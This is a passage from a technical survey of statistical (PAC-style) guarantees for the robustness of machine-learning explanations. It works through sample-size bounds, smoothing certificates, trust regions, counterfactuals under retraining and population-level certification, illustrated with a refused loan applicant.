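The ln|H| term comes back if the bank uses the same samples to choose the explanation and to certify it. Seldin compares learning to choosing an archer for a competition by having each candidate shoot once. With enough poor archers among the candidates, one will probably hit the bull's-eye by luck and go to the competition in place of a good one.

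Suppose a program generates 1,000 candidate lists for the refused applicant, tests each on 90 random additions, and gives the bank one that had no failures. In the worst case, the label changes on slightly more than 5 percent of additions to every candidate. Each candidate then has about a 1 percent chance of passing, so about ten pass, and the bank certifies one of them.

The union bound gives a sample size that makes this unlikely. The chance that any bad candidate passes is at most 1,000(1 − ε)<sup>N</sup>, which falls to 1 percent at 225 samples for each candidate. As in PAC learning, the required sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. There are about 2.9 × 10<sup>22</sup> ways to choose 20 answers out of 120, and 1,099 samples for each list would give the bank the same 1 percent limit, however the program searched among them.

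Testing on fresh samples is a less demanding remedy. The program may use any samples to pick a list, as long as it then tests only that list on 90 new additions. Because the list is fixed before the new draw, the bound for a single explanation applies. Seldin makes the same point about test sets. If a rule doesn't depend on the test data, its error rate on them equals its true error rate on average. Once an analyst has used those data to choose between rules, the chosen rule's error rate on them tends to be too low, even if the analyst still calls them a test set.

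However, a bank that repeats the whole test until it gets a pass can certify an explanation that falls short of the standard, even if it draws new samples each time. An explanation just short of the standard has about a 1 percent chance of passing one run of 90 samples, but a 63 percent chance of passing at least once in 100 runs.

Angluin dealt with this problem in PAC learning in 1988. Some learning methods propose a rule, ask a teacher whether it is right, and revise it when the teacher replies with a counterexample. She replaced the teacher with a no-failures test. The method checks its proposed rule on random labeled examples and returns the rule if it agrees with all of them. Otherwise, the first disagreement serves as the counterexample. Each new proposal gets a new, larger sample. The chance of wrongly accepting the first proposal is at most δ/2, the second δ/4, the third δ/8 and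 so on, so the total chance of accepting a wrong proposal is at most δ. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the first sample has 106 examples, and each later sample has about 14 more than the one before. A bank that tries one explanation after another could use the same schedule.

Methods such as LIME and SHAP often use random sampling to estimate their scores before the stability test, so a second run may list different features. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, use hypothesis tests to guarantee, with high probability, that the top-ranked features are the correct ones. This guarantee covers only the ranking, so a list could satisfy it and still fail the stability test.

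### What "likely" refers to

Jin and colleagues state in their no-failures theorem that if no sample changes the label, then with probability at least 1 − δ the explanation fails on at most a share ε of additions. Their proof bounds the chance that an explanation passes when it is not approximately robust. It doesn't show that an explanation which has passed is approximately robust with probability at least 1 − δ, although that is a natural reading of the theorem. To calculate the chance that an explanation which passed is bad, we also need to know how common robust explanations are among those that the bank tests.

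Suppose the bank tests explanations for 1,000 applicants with ε = δ = 0.05, which takes 59 samples each. Ten of the explanations are hard-stable, and the other 990 fall just short of a 95 percent stability rate. All ten stable ones pass, and each of the others passes with a probability of up to 5 percent, so about 50 of them may pass too. The bank then issues about 60 certificates, about 83 percent of them for explanations that are not approximately robust. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that each such explanation has at most a 5 percent chance of passing.

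That calculation assumes that every bad explanation only just misses the standard. If the 990 bad explanations instead changed the label on 10 percent of additions, about two would pass, and one certificate in six would be wrong. Explanations that change it much more often than that would almost never pass. So most wrong certificates go to explanations that narrowly miss the standard.

The natural reading is sometimes about right. If every stability rate between 0 and 1 were equally likely before the test, an explanation that passed all 59 checks would have a 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or 4.6 percent, chance of having a rate below 95 percent. The natural reading is badly wrong when robust explanations are rare and near misses are common.

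A PAC learner doesn't have this problem. Angluin's definition requires the learner to halt and output a rule on every run, and bounds the probability that this rule is bad. There is therefore no smaller group of passing runs in which bad rules could be more common. The basic PAC model can require an output every time because some rule in the class always fits the sample. In the agnostic setting, a learner that returned a rule only when it found a perfect fit would have the same problem as the bank. A list of 20 answers isn't guaranteed to be robust, so the bank's test must be able to end without a certificate.

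Estimating the stability rate is closer to the learner's case, since it always produces a number. If the bank reports all 1,000 estimates, it should expect at most 1,000δ of them to be off by more than ε. If it reports only the highest ones, they will tend to be too high, because picking the highest favors estimates that erred upward.

The bank could also give every applicant a certified explanation by lengthening each list until it passes. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) builds explanations this way, adding features in order of their scores until the explanation passes the paper's checks. The search always ends, because a list of all 120 answers is trivially stable, with nothing left to add. If the bank used the sampling test as its check at every step, with Angluin's growing samples, each applicant's final list would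 be bad with probability at most δ. At δ = 0.05, the bank should expect at most 50 bad explanations among 1,000 certificates, whereas the single test could produce about 50 among 60. If few short lists are robust, however, many applicants would get long ones.

The simplest way to address the base-rate problem is to make δ much smaller. Using 270 samples instead of 59 lowers δ to one in a million. The expected number of the 990 bad explanations that pass is then about 0.001, so nearly every certificate is sound. Each further factor of ten requires 45 more samples. Most bad explanations need fewer samples than this, because the program can stop at the first failure. For an explanation that fails on 5 percent of additions, the first failure comes after 20 draws on average.

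The bank can judge its certificates without knowing in advance how many explanations are robust, by multiplying δ by the number of explanations it tested and comparing the result with the number of certificates it issued. If it tested 1,000 explanations at δ = 0.05, chance alone could account for 50 certificates, so 60 would be weak evidence, whereas even ten would be strong evidence at δ = 0.000001. False certificates are hardly a problem at the settings Jin and colleagues chose, because they used their 150 samples for the no-failures test as well. At ε = 0.1, that test needs only 22 samples for δ = 0.1, and with 150 a bad explanation has about a one in seven million chance of passing.

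### Certifying a smoothed model instead

Xue and colleagues had earlier developed Multiplicative Smoothing (MuS), which certifies hard stability with certainty, without sampling any additions. MuS replaces the original model with a smoothed one, which blanks out a form's answers at random, keeping each with probability λ, and runs the original model on what remains. The original model outputs a probability for each label. The smoothed model averages these probabilities over all the ways of blanking the form and returns the label with the highest average.

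Adding one answer to a list changes each of these averages by at most λ. If the same random blanking is used for the list with and without the extra answer, the old model receives different inputs only when the blanking keeps that answer. This happens with probability λ, and the model's outputs always lie between 0 and 1. Similarly, adding r answers changes an average by at most rλ. The average for "refuse" can therefore fall by as much as rλ while the average for "approve" rises by as much as rλ, so the label cannot change as long as the gap between them is larger than 2rλ. The certified radius is thus the gap divided by 2λ. If λ = 1/8 and the smoothed model gives the list 0.9 for "refuse" and 0.1 for "approve", the radius is 0.8/0.25 = 3.2, and the explanation is hard-stable at radius 3. The certificate covers all 166,751 additions and has no δ.

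Averaging over every way of blanking 20 answers would take about a million runs of the model. Xue and colleagues noticed that the argument still holds when answers aren't kept independently, as long as each one is kept with probability λ. They give every answer a position on a dial with 64 positions, turn the dial by a random amount, and keep the answers that land in a fixed section covering a share λ of the dial. There are only 64 possible turns, so 64 runs give the exact average.

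The certificate holds only for the smoothed model, which may decide differently from the original. Suppose the bank's model refuses anyone who reports a missed payment and approves everyone else, including applicants who leave that answer blank. With λ = 1/4, the blanking hides the missed payment three times out of four. The smoothed model gives "refuse" 0.25 and "approve" 0.75, so it approves an applicant whom the original model refuses. Xue considers the loss of accuracy from heavy smoothing the method's main limitation.

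Larger radii require heavier smoothing. The gap between two probabilities is at most 1, so the certified radius is at most 1/(2λ). Certifying one addition therefore requires λ ≤ 1/2, and certifying radius 3 requires λ ≤ 1/6. At λ = 1/6, the old model receives on average about three of the 20 listed answers in each run. At λ = 1/20, the limit for radius 10, it receives an average of one. To certify that no addition of any size changes the label, Xue and colleagues combine this result with a similar one for removing unlisted answers from the complete form. In the bank's case, each result would have to reach radius 50, so λ could be at most 1/100.

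The certified radius can also greatly understate the stability of the smoothed model itself. Suppose the old model refuses any form that shows at least one of 20 warning signs, the applicant has all 20, and the explanation lists exactly those. The other 100 answers never affect the label, so the explanation is hard-stable at every radius. With λ = 1/4 and independent blanking, the smoothed model gives "refuse" a probability of about 0.997, and the certified radius is 0.994/0.5, which rounds down to 1. The method uses the same limit on sensitivity, λ, for every model and form, and this model is much less sensitive to the unlisted answers than that limit allows. Xue and colleagues concluded from attacks on their own smoothed models that the certified radii were quite conservative.

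The sampling test is the better fit for a bank that wants to explain the decisions of the model it already uses. MuS is stronger where someone might deliberately look for an addition that overturns the explanation, because its certificate rules out every such addition within its radius. A sampling certificate can hold even when thousands of such additions exist, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are statistical and may be insufficient in some high-stakes settings.

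The bank can also smooth the model lightly and then run the sampling test on it. In their proof about how this affects the stability rate, Jin and colleagues write the model's score as a sum of terms, one for each group of answers, where a term counts only if every answer in its group is present. Random blanking keeps all k answers in a group with probability λ<sup>k</sup>, so smoothing multiplies that group's term by λ<sup>k</sup>. Adding answers changes the score only through groups that include at least one added answer, and smoothing shrinks each of these terms to at most λ times its original size.

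Let Q be the average total size of the terms that a random addition brings in, and let γ be the change in score needed to change the label. The size of the change in score averages at most Q, so it can reach γ for at most a share Q/γ of additions. At most that share of additions can therefore change the label, and after smoothing the limit is λQ/γ, which is half as large when λ = 1/2. The published proof includes only groups that consist entirely of added answers and omits groups that mix listed and added ones, but the conclusion still holds if Q includes the mixed groups. The result also assumes that γ is the same before and after smoothing. In practice, smoothing can move the score closer to the point where the label changes, or past it, as happened to the applicant with the missed payment.

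## Guarantees of the same form for regions, retrained models and whole populations

Between the certainty that smoothing gives and the statistical guarantee of a sampling test, there is also a middle course. Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, who verify object detectors, sort the methods for neural networks into three groups:

- *Formal verification* proves that every input in a stated set keeps some property, such as its label.
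- *Probabilistic verification* proves that an input drawn from a stated distribution keeps the property with probability at least 1 − ε.
- *PAC verification* draws random inputs and concludes, with confidence 1 − δ, that this probability is at least 1 − ε.

MuS belongs to the formal group, although its guarantee is about the smoothed model, and the sampling test of Jin and colleagues belongs to the PAC group. The bank could find the exact stability rate by running its model on all 166,751 additions of up to three answers and counting the failures, which is probabilistic verification by brute force. For sets too large to check in full, *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the input space into regions and looks for ones that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe. If the safe regions hold 93 percent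 of the probability and the unsafe ones 2 percent, the true probability of safety lies between 93 and 98 percent. Splitting the undecided regions narrows the range.

Formal and probabilistic methods work through a network's internal nodes, which keeps them from scaling to large networks, while PAC methods need only the outputs. Researchers have also applied PAC guarantees to several objects other than feature lists. What the guarantee means depends on what the program samples, what ε measures and what δ covers.

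### The largest box in which an explanation holds

LIME can also return a formula instead of a list. The formula is a weighted sum of features that approximates the model's score near one applicant. Suppose another model at the bank gives applicants a score between 0 and 1 from numerical features such as income, debt and years in the job. LIME fits a formula around one applicant, and a loan officer wants to know how far from her figures the formula still approximates the model. If it also holds for people with similar figures, the bank can reuse it instead of computing a new one for each person.

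In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) look for the largest box centered on the applicant in which the formula's *fidelity* stays at or above a threshold θ. In a box of half-width w, each rescaled feature may differ from hers by up to w. Fidelity is 1 minus the gap between the model's score and the formula's, so with θ = 0.75 the formula may be off by at most 0.25 anywhere in the box.

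The box contains infinitely many points, so a program that can only query the model has to sample them. It tests one box, and if no sampled point falls below the threshold, it tries a larger one. If a point does fall below, it tries a box halfway between the largest one that passed and the one that failed. Each new test queries the model only at points outside the largest box that has passed.

Dhurandhar and colleagues compare three ways of spending a budget of Q queries on one test:

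- *Uniform* sampling draws Q points at random from the shell.
- *Uniform incremental* sampling works in rounds. It draws random centers and then points close to each center. With Q = 1,000 it has about 100 queries per round, which it spends on 50 points around each of 2 centers, then 25 around each of 4, and so on.
- *Adaptive incremental* sampling moves its queries toward the centers near which it found the lowest fidelity. In a round with 16 centers it takes one point near each and keeps the 8 worst centers. It takes 3 points near each of those, then 6 near each of the worst 4, and 12 near each of the last 2.

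The bound for uniform sampling uses three quantities. Let f\* be the lowest fidelity anywhere in the box and f̂ the lowest that the sample found, which can't be below f\*. Let F(v) be the probability that a random point has a fidelity of at most v. The sample's minimum exceeds f\* + ε only if all Q points miss the part of the box where fidelity is at most f\* + ε. That happens with probability (1 − F(f\* + ε))<sup>Q</sup>, so

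P(f̂ − f\* ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − e<sup>−Q·F(f\* + ε)</sup>.

This is the no-failures argument again, with F(f\* + ε) as the share that the sample must hit. If Q is at least ln(1/δ)/F(f\* + ε), a box whose worst point lies at least ε below the threshold passes with probability at most δ. The returned box consists of several shells, each with its own sample. The theorem uses the strongest of the shells' bounds, because only one shell's sample needs to come within ε of f\*.

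The bounds for incremental and adaptive sampling have the same form, but they include only the points near the most useful center, and F becomes the probability that a point drawn near that center has low fidelity. If that center is close to the spot with the lowest fidelity, this probability is much higher than for a point drawn from the whole shell. With 16 centers and 100 queries, incremental sampling puts 6 points near the most useful center and adaptive sampling about 23.

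### Most of the box, or all of it up to a margin

In the trust-region bound, ε is a margin of quality, not a share of the perturbations. An explanation with this guarantee is *robust up to a margin*, meaning that it falls short of the standard by at most ε, even at the worst point. By contrast, an explanation that is *robust on most perturbations* meets the standard on all but a share of at most ε of them.

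Neither property implies the other. Suppose the threshold θ is 0.75. If one point in a million in a box has a fidelity of 0.1 and all the others have 0.9, the explanation is robust on all but a millionth of the box, but its worst point falls short of the threshold by 0.65. If every point has a fidelity of 0.74, the explanation is robust up to a margin of 0.01, but no point in the box meets the threshold.

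The two also differ in how many queries they need. Ninety uniform draws without a failure are enough to guarantee, at δ = 0.01, that at least 95 percent of the sampled region meets the threshold, however many features the model has. The number of draws for a margin of 0.05 depends on F, which can shrink very quickly as features are added. Suppose each feature runs from −1 to 1 across the box, and the formula's error at a point is a quarter of the absolute value of the features' average. The fidelity is then 0.75 at two opposite corners and higher everywhere else. To come within 0.05 of that minimum, the sample must include a point whose average is above 0.8 or below −0.8. A random point has such an average with probability 20 percent with one feature, 4 percent with two, and about one in 1.8 million with ten. At δ = 0.01, the bound therefore requires 24, 116 and about 8.4 million queries.

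The bank doesn't know F, so it can't calculate this number in advance. Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate F from the fidelities already sampled in the test. Fidelity is a single number however many features there are, so standard methods for smoothing a histogram apply. But the formula needs F at the point f\* + ε, and f\* is unknown too, so they substitute either the sample's minimum f̂ or the threshold θ. Using f̂ overstates the confidence, because f̂ is never below f\*. Using θ gives a cautious estimate, provided that the box meets the threshold, which is what the test was meant to establish. The result is an estimate of the confidence, not a proved bound, and it is least reliable when the region of low fidelity is so small that no sampled point came near it.

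Their other route avoids F by using extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample. As Q grows without limit, the probability that f̂ is within ε of the minimum approaches (1 + g/ε)<sup>−d/2</sup>, where g is the gap between the two lowest sampled fidelities and d is the number of features. With a gap of 0.001 and ε = 0.05, this gives 91 percent for 10 features but 37 percent for 100. The formula also describes only the limit, not how close a sample of a given size comes to it.

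Knowledge of the model can replace some of the sampling. If the model's score never changes by more than l per unit of distance, and the formula is exact at the applicant, then the formula's error at any point is at most (‖α‖ + l) times the point's distance from her. Here ‖α‖ is the length of the formula's weight vector. With ‖α‖ = 1 and l = 1.5, the error is at most 0.25, the allowed limit, at every point within 0.1 of her. The search can start from a box inside that distance before making any queries.

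### An offer that has to survive retraining

People may act on a counterfactual explanation, only to find that retraining the model has made it invalid. *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Marzari, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a bank that refuses an applicant a loan and tells them that a medium credit rating instead of a low one would have secured it. While the applicant works on the rating, the bank retrains its model. If the new model also refuses the improved application, the bank has contradicted itself and may be liable.

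Here the perturbation is a change to the model. A *plausible* shift of size s changes each network parameter by at most s, and a counterfactual is robust at size s if every network within that limit still approves it. Deciding this exactly is NP-complete, so Marzari and colleagues test the counterfactual on n networks drawn at random from within the limit. If all n approve it, they certify with a stated confidence that at least a share R of all networks within the limit would approve it.

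The number n comes from an older statistical result on *tolerance limits*, which use the extremes of a sample to bound all but a small share of a population. Suppose we rank all the altered networks by the score they give the improved application. The probability that none of the n sampled networks is in the lowest-scoring share 1 − R is R<sup>n</sup>. So with probability 1 − R<sup>n</sup>, at least one is, and at least a share R of all the networks give a score no lower than the lowest in the sample. If that lowest score is above the approval line of 0.5, all the networks in that share approve the application.

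Writing R as 1 − ε and the confidence as 1 − δ turns this into the no-failures formula, n ≥ ln(δ)/ln(1 − ε). For a share of 0.995 with confidence 0.999, the formula gives 1,378.09, so the bank needs 1,379 networks. Marzari and colleagues round down to 1,378, which makes no practical difference. They also print the remaining share as 0.05 instead of 0.005, which makes the guarantee look ten times weaker than it is. The bank learns slightly more from the tolerance limit than from a count of approvals. If the lowest of the 1,379 scores is 0.46, the bank can't certify approval, but it can say with confidence 0.999 that at least 99.5 percent of the altered networks score the application at 0.46 or higher.

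Their algorithm, APΔS, uses this test to search for the largest size of shift that a counterfactual can tolerate. It starts with a size of 0.0001, doubles it until some sampled network no longer gives the counterfactual the desired outcome, and then narrows the range by repeated halving. If every network up to some size gives the desired outcome, the test cannot fail at that size, so the search can't stop far short of it. The 2024 article states that the returned size is at least the true limit. *Probabilistically Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (Marzari, Leofante and colleagues, 2025) corrects this lower bound to the true limit minus 0.0001, the step at which the search stops.

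However, the lemma covers only one size fixed in advance, and the algorithm runs 22 tests to end at a size of about 0.115. Each test has a chance of up to 0.001 of passing a size that it should reject, so by the union bound, the confidence in the final answer is about 97.8 percent instead of 99.9. Drawing 1,995 networks per test would restore the 99.9 percent confidence. The trust-region search has the same weakness, since it also tests one box after another. Marzari and colleagues also test repeatedly when they use APΔS to generate counterfactuals. Their program proposes a counterfactual, tests it, and allows a greater distance from the original application if it fails. A bank that does this could use Angluin's schedule of growing samples to account for the repeated tests.

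Hamman and colleagues use a different notion of model change, *naturally occurring* shifts, in which the network's parameters may change by any amount as long as its behavior stays similar. For each input, the average output over the possible new models must equal the old model's output, and the outputs must vary little around that average for inputs that resemble the data. Marzari and colleagues prove that neither notion contains the other.

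Marzari and colleagues describe a tiny network that gives a counterfactual a score of 0.52. They let each of its six weights vary uniformly by up to 0.3. Because the network replaces negative intermediate values with zero, the average score of the altered networks is about 0.5199, so these shifts are plausible but not naturally occurring. The difference is tiny here, but in the trained networks they tested, the average moved detectably for most counterfactuals.

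For the other direction, the 2025 article describes a network that outputs 0.5 for every input up to a cutoff, set at the largest value in the data. Raising the cutoff doesn't change the output for any input in the data, so all these changes occur naturally. But the cutoff can rise by any amount, so no limit on the size of a plausible shift includes them all.

A guarantee for naturally occurring shifts therefore doesn't protect an applicant against every small change to the weights. Nor does a guarantee for small changes cover a large change to the weights that leaves the model's behavior on the data the same. In APΔS, ε is a share of the networks within a size limit, under random draws from that set, not the chance that the applicant will lose the offer when the bank next retrains its model.

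### One sample for a whole population

The guarantees so far are about one applicant at a time. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) certify a classifier for a whole population of inputs. For each input, they record the model's *confidence*, which is the probability it assigns to the label it returns, and the label's *robustness*, which is the distance from the input to the closest input with a different label. For a refused applicant, robustness is the distance to her nearest counterfactual.

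A classifier that returns more than one label cannot be robust at every input, because a small change can flip the label of an input near a boundary. Blohm and colleagues therefore limit the claim to confident predictions. The bank might want to know that, among applicants about whom the model is at least 90 percent confident, at most 1 percent could get the opposite decision by changing their form by less than a distance ρ.

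If the bank fixed the confidence level κ and the distance ρ in advance, it could simply use the no-failures test, drawing applicants at random and checking that none of them gets a prediction that is both confident and fragile. Blohm and colleagues want a guarantee that holds for every pair of κ and ρ at once, so that the bank can choose the pair after looking at the sample. There are infinitely many pairs, so adding up the chance of error for each one doesn't give a useful bound.

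The guarantees for regions use ε-nets, which Haussler and Welzl introduced in 1986 for searching geometric data. An ε-net for a family of regions is a set of points with at least one in every region that has probability ε or more. So if a sample is an ε-net, any region in the family that contains none of its points has probability below ε, even if we choose the region after looking at the sample.

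If the family has a finite VC dimension d, the argument from an imagined second sample shows that s random points form an ε-net with probability at least 1 − δ when

s ≥ (2/(ε ln 2)) · (ln(1/δ) + d ln(2s) − ln(1 − e<sup>−εs/8</sup>)).

The number s appears on both sides, so a computer has to find the smallest value that works.

Blohm and colleagues plot each input on a chart with confidence on one axis and robustness on the other. The counterexamples to a claim about κ and ρ are the points with confidence at least κ and robustness below ρ, which form a quadrant. The family of all such quadrants has VC dimension 2. If one point lies above and to the right of another, quadrants can pick out every subset of the two. This is impossible for three points, because a quadrant that contains the point of lowest confidence and the point of highest robustness must contain all three. The dimension is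 2 for any model and any number of input features, so the sample size doesn't depend on either. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the sample size is 1,161, about 13 times the 90 draws needed for one fixed pair of κ and ρ.

At this stage ε is a share of all inputs, which can be misleading. If only one applicant in a thousand gets a confidence above 0.99, fragile applicants above that level make up at most 0.1 percent of all applicants, even if every applicant above it is fragile. The fragile share among confident inputs is more useful. To bound it, Blohm and colleagues use the same sample to show that at least a share p of all inputs reach the confidence level, then divide ε by p. The bounds on the two shares each get half of δ. With ε = 0.0001 and p = 0.01, at most 1 percent of the confident inputs are fragile, and the guarantee takes 989,534 samples. With ε = 0.0025 and p = 0.05, the limit is 5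 percent and the guarantee takes 31,635 samples. They give no such guarantee for confidence levels that too few of the sampled inputs reach.

For each confidence level, the bank can look up the lowest robustness it observed among sampled applicants with at least that confidence. These minimums form a staircase on the chart. For an applicant with a confidence of 0.9, the bank uses the staircase's value at 0.9 as a lower limit on her robustness. The limit of ε/p on exceptions applies to the whole group of applicants with a confidence of 0.9 or more, and she might belong to a small subgroup with many exceptions. For a random applicant who looks up her own value, the chance that it is too high is below ε times the number of steps. With 60 steps and ε = 0.0001, the chance is below 0.6 percent.

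Each draw also needs a robustness measurement. Blohm and colleagues leave this to an "oracle", which can be any method that measures the distance to the closest input with a different label. They used formal verification tools, which prove that no such input exists within some distance, and an adversarial attack, which searches for one. An attack may miss the closest input and overestimate the distance, so a certificate based on an attack covers only the changes that the attack would find.

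The bank has to draw these applicants from its population and can't generate them with its own random numbers, so, as in PAC learning, the guarantee depends on the sample coming from the right distribution. If the sample comes from another distribution, whose probability for any event differs from the population's by at most Λ, the limit rises from ε/p to (ε + Λ)/(p − Λ). For ε = 0.0001 and p = 0.01, a difference of 0.001 raises the limit from 1 percent to about 12 percent, and a difference of 0.005 raises it above 100 percent, which makes the guarantee empty. Blohm and colleagues faced this problem because they imitated fresh images by adding random noise to held-out ones.

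Their theorems are about labels, but the proof requires only that each input have two numbers, so the bank could plot the stability of explanations on the chart instead. For each sampled applicant, it would record the model's confidence and the largest radius, up to 3, at which her list of 20 answers is hard-stable. This takes at most 166,751 runs of the model per applicant, or about 194 million for 1,161 applicants. The guarantee would then cover the explanations of the whole population. It would also avoid the base-rate problem of the certificates for single explanations, because the sample includes the applicants whose explanations are fragile.

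### Learning a stand-in for the model

The tests above use samples to check an explanation, a counterfactual or a classifier that already exists. *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) instead fits a new model to the samples. Its tool, DeepPAC, learns a simple stand-in for the network within a box around an input, then analyzes the stand-in.

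They approximate the score of a competing label minus the score of the current one. The label stays the same as long as this difference is negative for every competing label. The stand-in is an *affine* function, a constant plus a weighted sum of the features, which is the same form as LIME's formulas. DeepPAC chooses the coefficients to minimize λ, the largest error on the sampled points. It then finds the stand-in's maximum over the box, which is easy because the signs of the weights determine a corner where the maximum occurs. If this maximum plus λ is below zero, DeepPAC declares the network robust.

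The guarantee for the fit comes from *scenario optimization*, a technique from control engineering. It replaces infinitely many constraints, one for each point of the box, with those for K random points. If the program chooses m numbers and

K ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the solution breaks the constraints on at most a share ε of the box. So the stand-in is off by more than λ on at most that share. The label can change only at such points, and the network is therefore robust on most perturbations in the usual sense.

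Li and colleagues work through a network with two inputs and two labels. The program's variables are three coefficients and λ, so m = 4, and with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001 it needs 2,182 samples. The resulting stand-in is −22.4051 + 2.800x₁ − 9.095x₂, with λ = 9.821. Its highest value in the box is −10.51, at the corner x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1. Adding λ gives −0.69, so the network passes.

A no-failures test on the labels would have supported the same formal conclusion with 688 samples and no stand-in. DeepPAC needs more samples because it chooses its stand-in from a class of functions with m adjustable numbers, but its test is stricter. Random points seldom land near a corner of a box with many features, so the label test can pass even when the scores are heading toward a change there. The stand-in extends the trend in the scores to the corner. Li and colleagues point out that the label test amounts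 to using the constant 0 as the stand-in for a function that is 0 where the label stays the same and 1 where it changes.

The number of samples required grows with the number of features. For images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels and ten possible labels, the stand-in has 7,065 coefficients. Even with ε at 0.4, the formula requires more than 35,000 samples, and the calculation needed more than 10 gigabytes of memory. Li and colleagues therefore fit the coefficients in smaller pieces, fix them, and draw fresh samples to determine λ alone. Because λ is then the only unknown, m = 1, and 1,582 samples are enough at ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, whatever the size of the image. This is another form of the remedy of testing on fresh samples. Only 688 samples are needed here, because λ is the largest error in the fresh sample, so the tolerance limit that Marzari and colleagues use applies. Liu and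 colleagues use a similar method for object detectors. They estimate the shape of the region of possible outputs from one sample and use another sample only to choose how far to stretch it.

### Learning a classifier whose counterfactuals are stable

Xu and Wu (2024), in *Weak Robust Compatibility Between Learning Algorithms and Counterfactual Explanation Generation Algorithms*, use the PAC definition itself, for which they cite a text by Haussler and Warmuth. Their samples are labeled training examples, as in Valiant's model, and they bound the stability of the counterfactuals that the trained classifier produces.

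Xu and Wu first need a measure of stability. An applicant may be almost equally close to approval by earning more and by owing less. A tiny change to her form can then switch her nearest counterfactual from one to the other, although her distance to approval barely changes. They think it is unfair to blame the explanation method for this switch, because the shape of the decision boundary causes it. Their measure, *weak robust compatibility* (WRC), therefore compares only distances. For an input x, it takes the difference between x's distance to its nearest counterfactual and that of each nearby input y, then adds up these differences, giving closer neighbors more weight. A low WRC means that similar applicants are about equally far from approval.

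A class of classifiers is *PAC WRC-Approximable* if there are a learning algorithm, an explanation method and a polynomial that satisfy the following condition for every distribution. When the number of training examples is at least the value of the polynomial at 1/ε and 1/δ, with probability at least 1 − δ the average WRC of the trained classifier is within ε of that of the best classifier in the class. Because the guarantee is relative to the best classifier, as in agnostic learning, the trained classifier's counterfactuals can be just as unstable as the best classifier's.

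Their main theorem is that PAC learnability is sufficient for this under several assumptions. The counterfactual must be the nearest input with another label, and the density of inputs must lie between two positive constants. Few inputs can have a nearly equal chance of either label, so that a classifier with nearly the best error also agrees with the best classifier on nearly all inputs. The decision boundaries must be smooth, so that two boundaries with little volume between them can't be far apart anywhere.

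The bound on how much counterfactuals change tightens slowly as the classifier's error falls. If the trained classifier's error is within ε of the best, the theorem bounds the gap in WRC by a constant times ε<sup>κγ/(γ+l)</sup>, where γ measures the smoothness of the boundary, inputs have l + 1 features, and κ comes from the assumption about near coin tosses. With ten features, γ = 2 and κ = 1, the exponent is 2/11, so the bank would have to cut the excess error by a factor of about 45 to halve the bound.

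The theorem also needs a narrower reading than its wording suggests. Xu and Wu note that the smooth functions they use as boundaries form a class of infinite VC dimension, as do the classifiers built from them. Blumer and colleagues proved that no such class is PAC learnable under every distribution, so the theorem's condition could never hold in the standard sense. It can hold if learnability means learnability under the distributions that satisfy the assumptions. But then the conclusion also covers only those distributions, while the definition requires it to cover every distribution.

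### The guarantees side by side

The last column gives the number of draws for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01.

| Guarantee | One draw | What ε measures | What δ covers | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a feature list (Jin and colleagues) | a way of adding up to r features | share of additions that change the label | a list that fails the standard passes | 90 |
| Trust region (Dhurandhar and colleagues) | a point in the box | shortfall in quality at the worst point | a box that falls short by ε or more passes | depends on F; 24 to 8.4 million in the example |
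| Counterfactual under model change (Marzari and colleagues) | an altered network | share of altered networks that refuse | a counterfactual that fails the standard passes, at one size of shift | 90 |
| Whole population (Blohm and colleagues) | an input from the population | share of inputs that are confident and fragile | the sample misses a region of probability ε or more | 1,161 |
| Affine stand-in (Li and colleagues) | a point in the box, with its scores | share of the box where the stand-in is off by more than λ | an unlucky sample gives a worse fit than this | 345 for two features and two labels |
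| PAC WRC-Approximability (Xu and Wu) | a labeled training example | gap in average WRC between the trained and the best classifier | an unlucky training sample gives a larger gap | some polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ |

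## What proofs show about the cost and limits of exact guarantees

The refused applicant would prefer a list of answers that settles her case whatever the rest of her form contains to a guarantee that allows exceptions. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) traces work on such exact explanations to two independent teams who wanted a formal alternative to methods such as LIME and SHAP. An explanation from those methods can fit both an approved loan and a declined one, in which case it accounts for neither. But exact lists are often too long to read, and finding short ones can take a prohibitive amount of computation.

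### Exact and probabilistic sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason guarantees the label whatever the unlisted answers are, and a probabilistic sufficient reason does so with probability at least p. Most theoretical papers compute this probability by counting all matching forms equally, as if each unlisted answer were chosen uniformly at random. Under this weighting, the two definitions are the same when p = 1.

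*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the definitions with a small decision tree. Features 1 and 2 each take a value from 1 to 4, and feature 3 is 1 or 2, so there are 32 possible inputs. The tree returns "yes" if exactly one of the first two features equals 1, and "no" if both do. If neither does, it returns "yes" when feature 3 is 2 and "no" when it is 1. The input to explain is (4, 4, 2), which gets a "yes".

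| Features held fixed | Matching inputs | Matching inputs labeled "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 32 | 21 (65.6%) |
| 2 | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 (50%) |
| 3 | 16 | 15 (93.75%) |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 4 (100%) |

Features 1 and 3 together are a sufficient reason. Feature 3 alone isn't, because the input (1, 1, 2) gets a "no", but fixing only feature 3 keeps the label in 15 of 16 cases. Izza and colleagues set the threshold at 0.93, so feature 3 qualifies as a probabilistic sufficient reason, and accepting one exception halves the length of the explanation.

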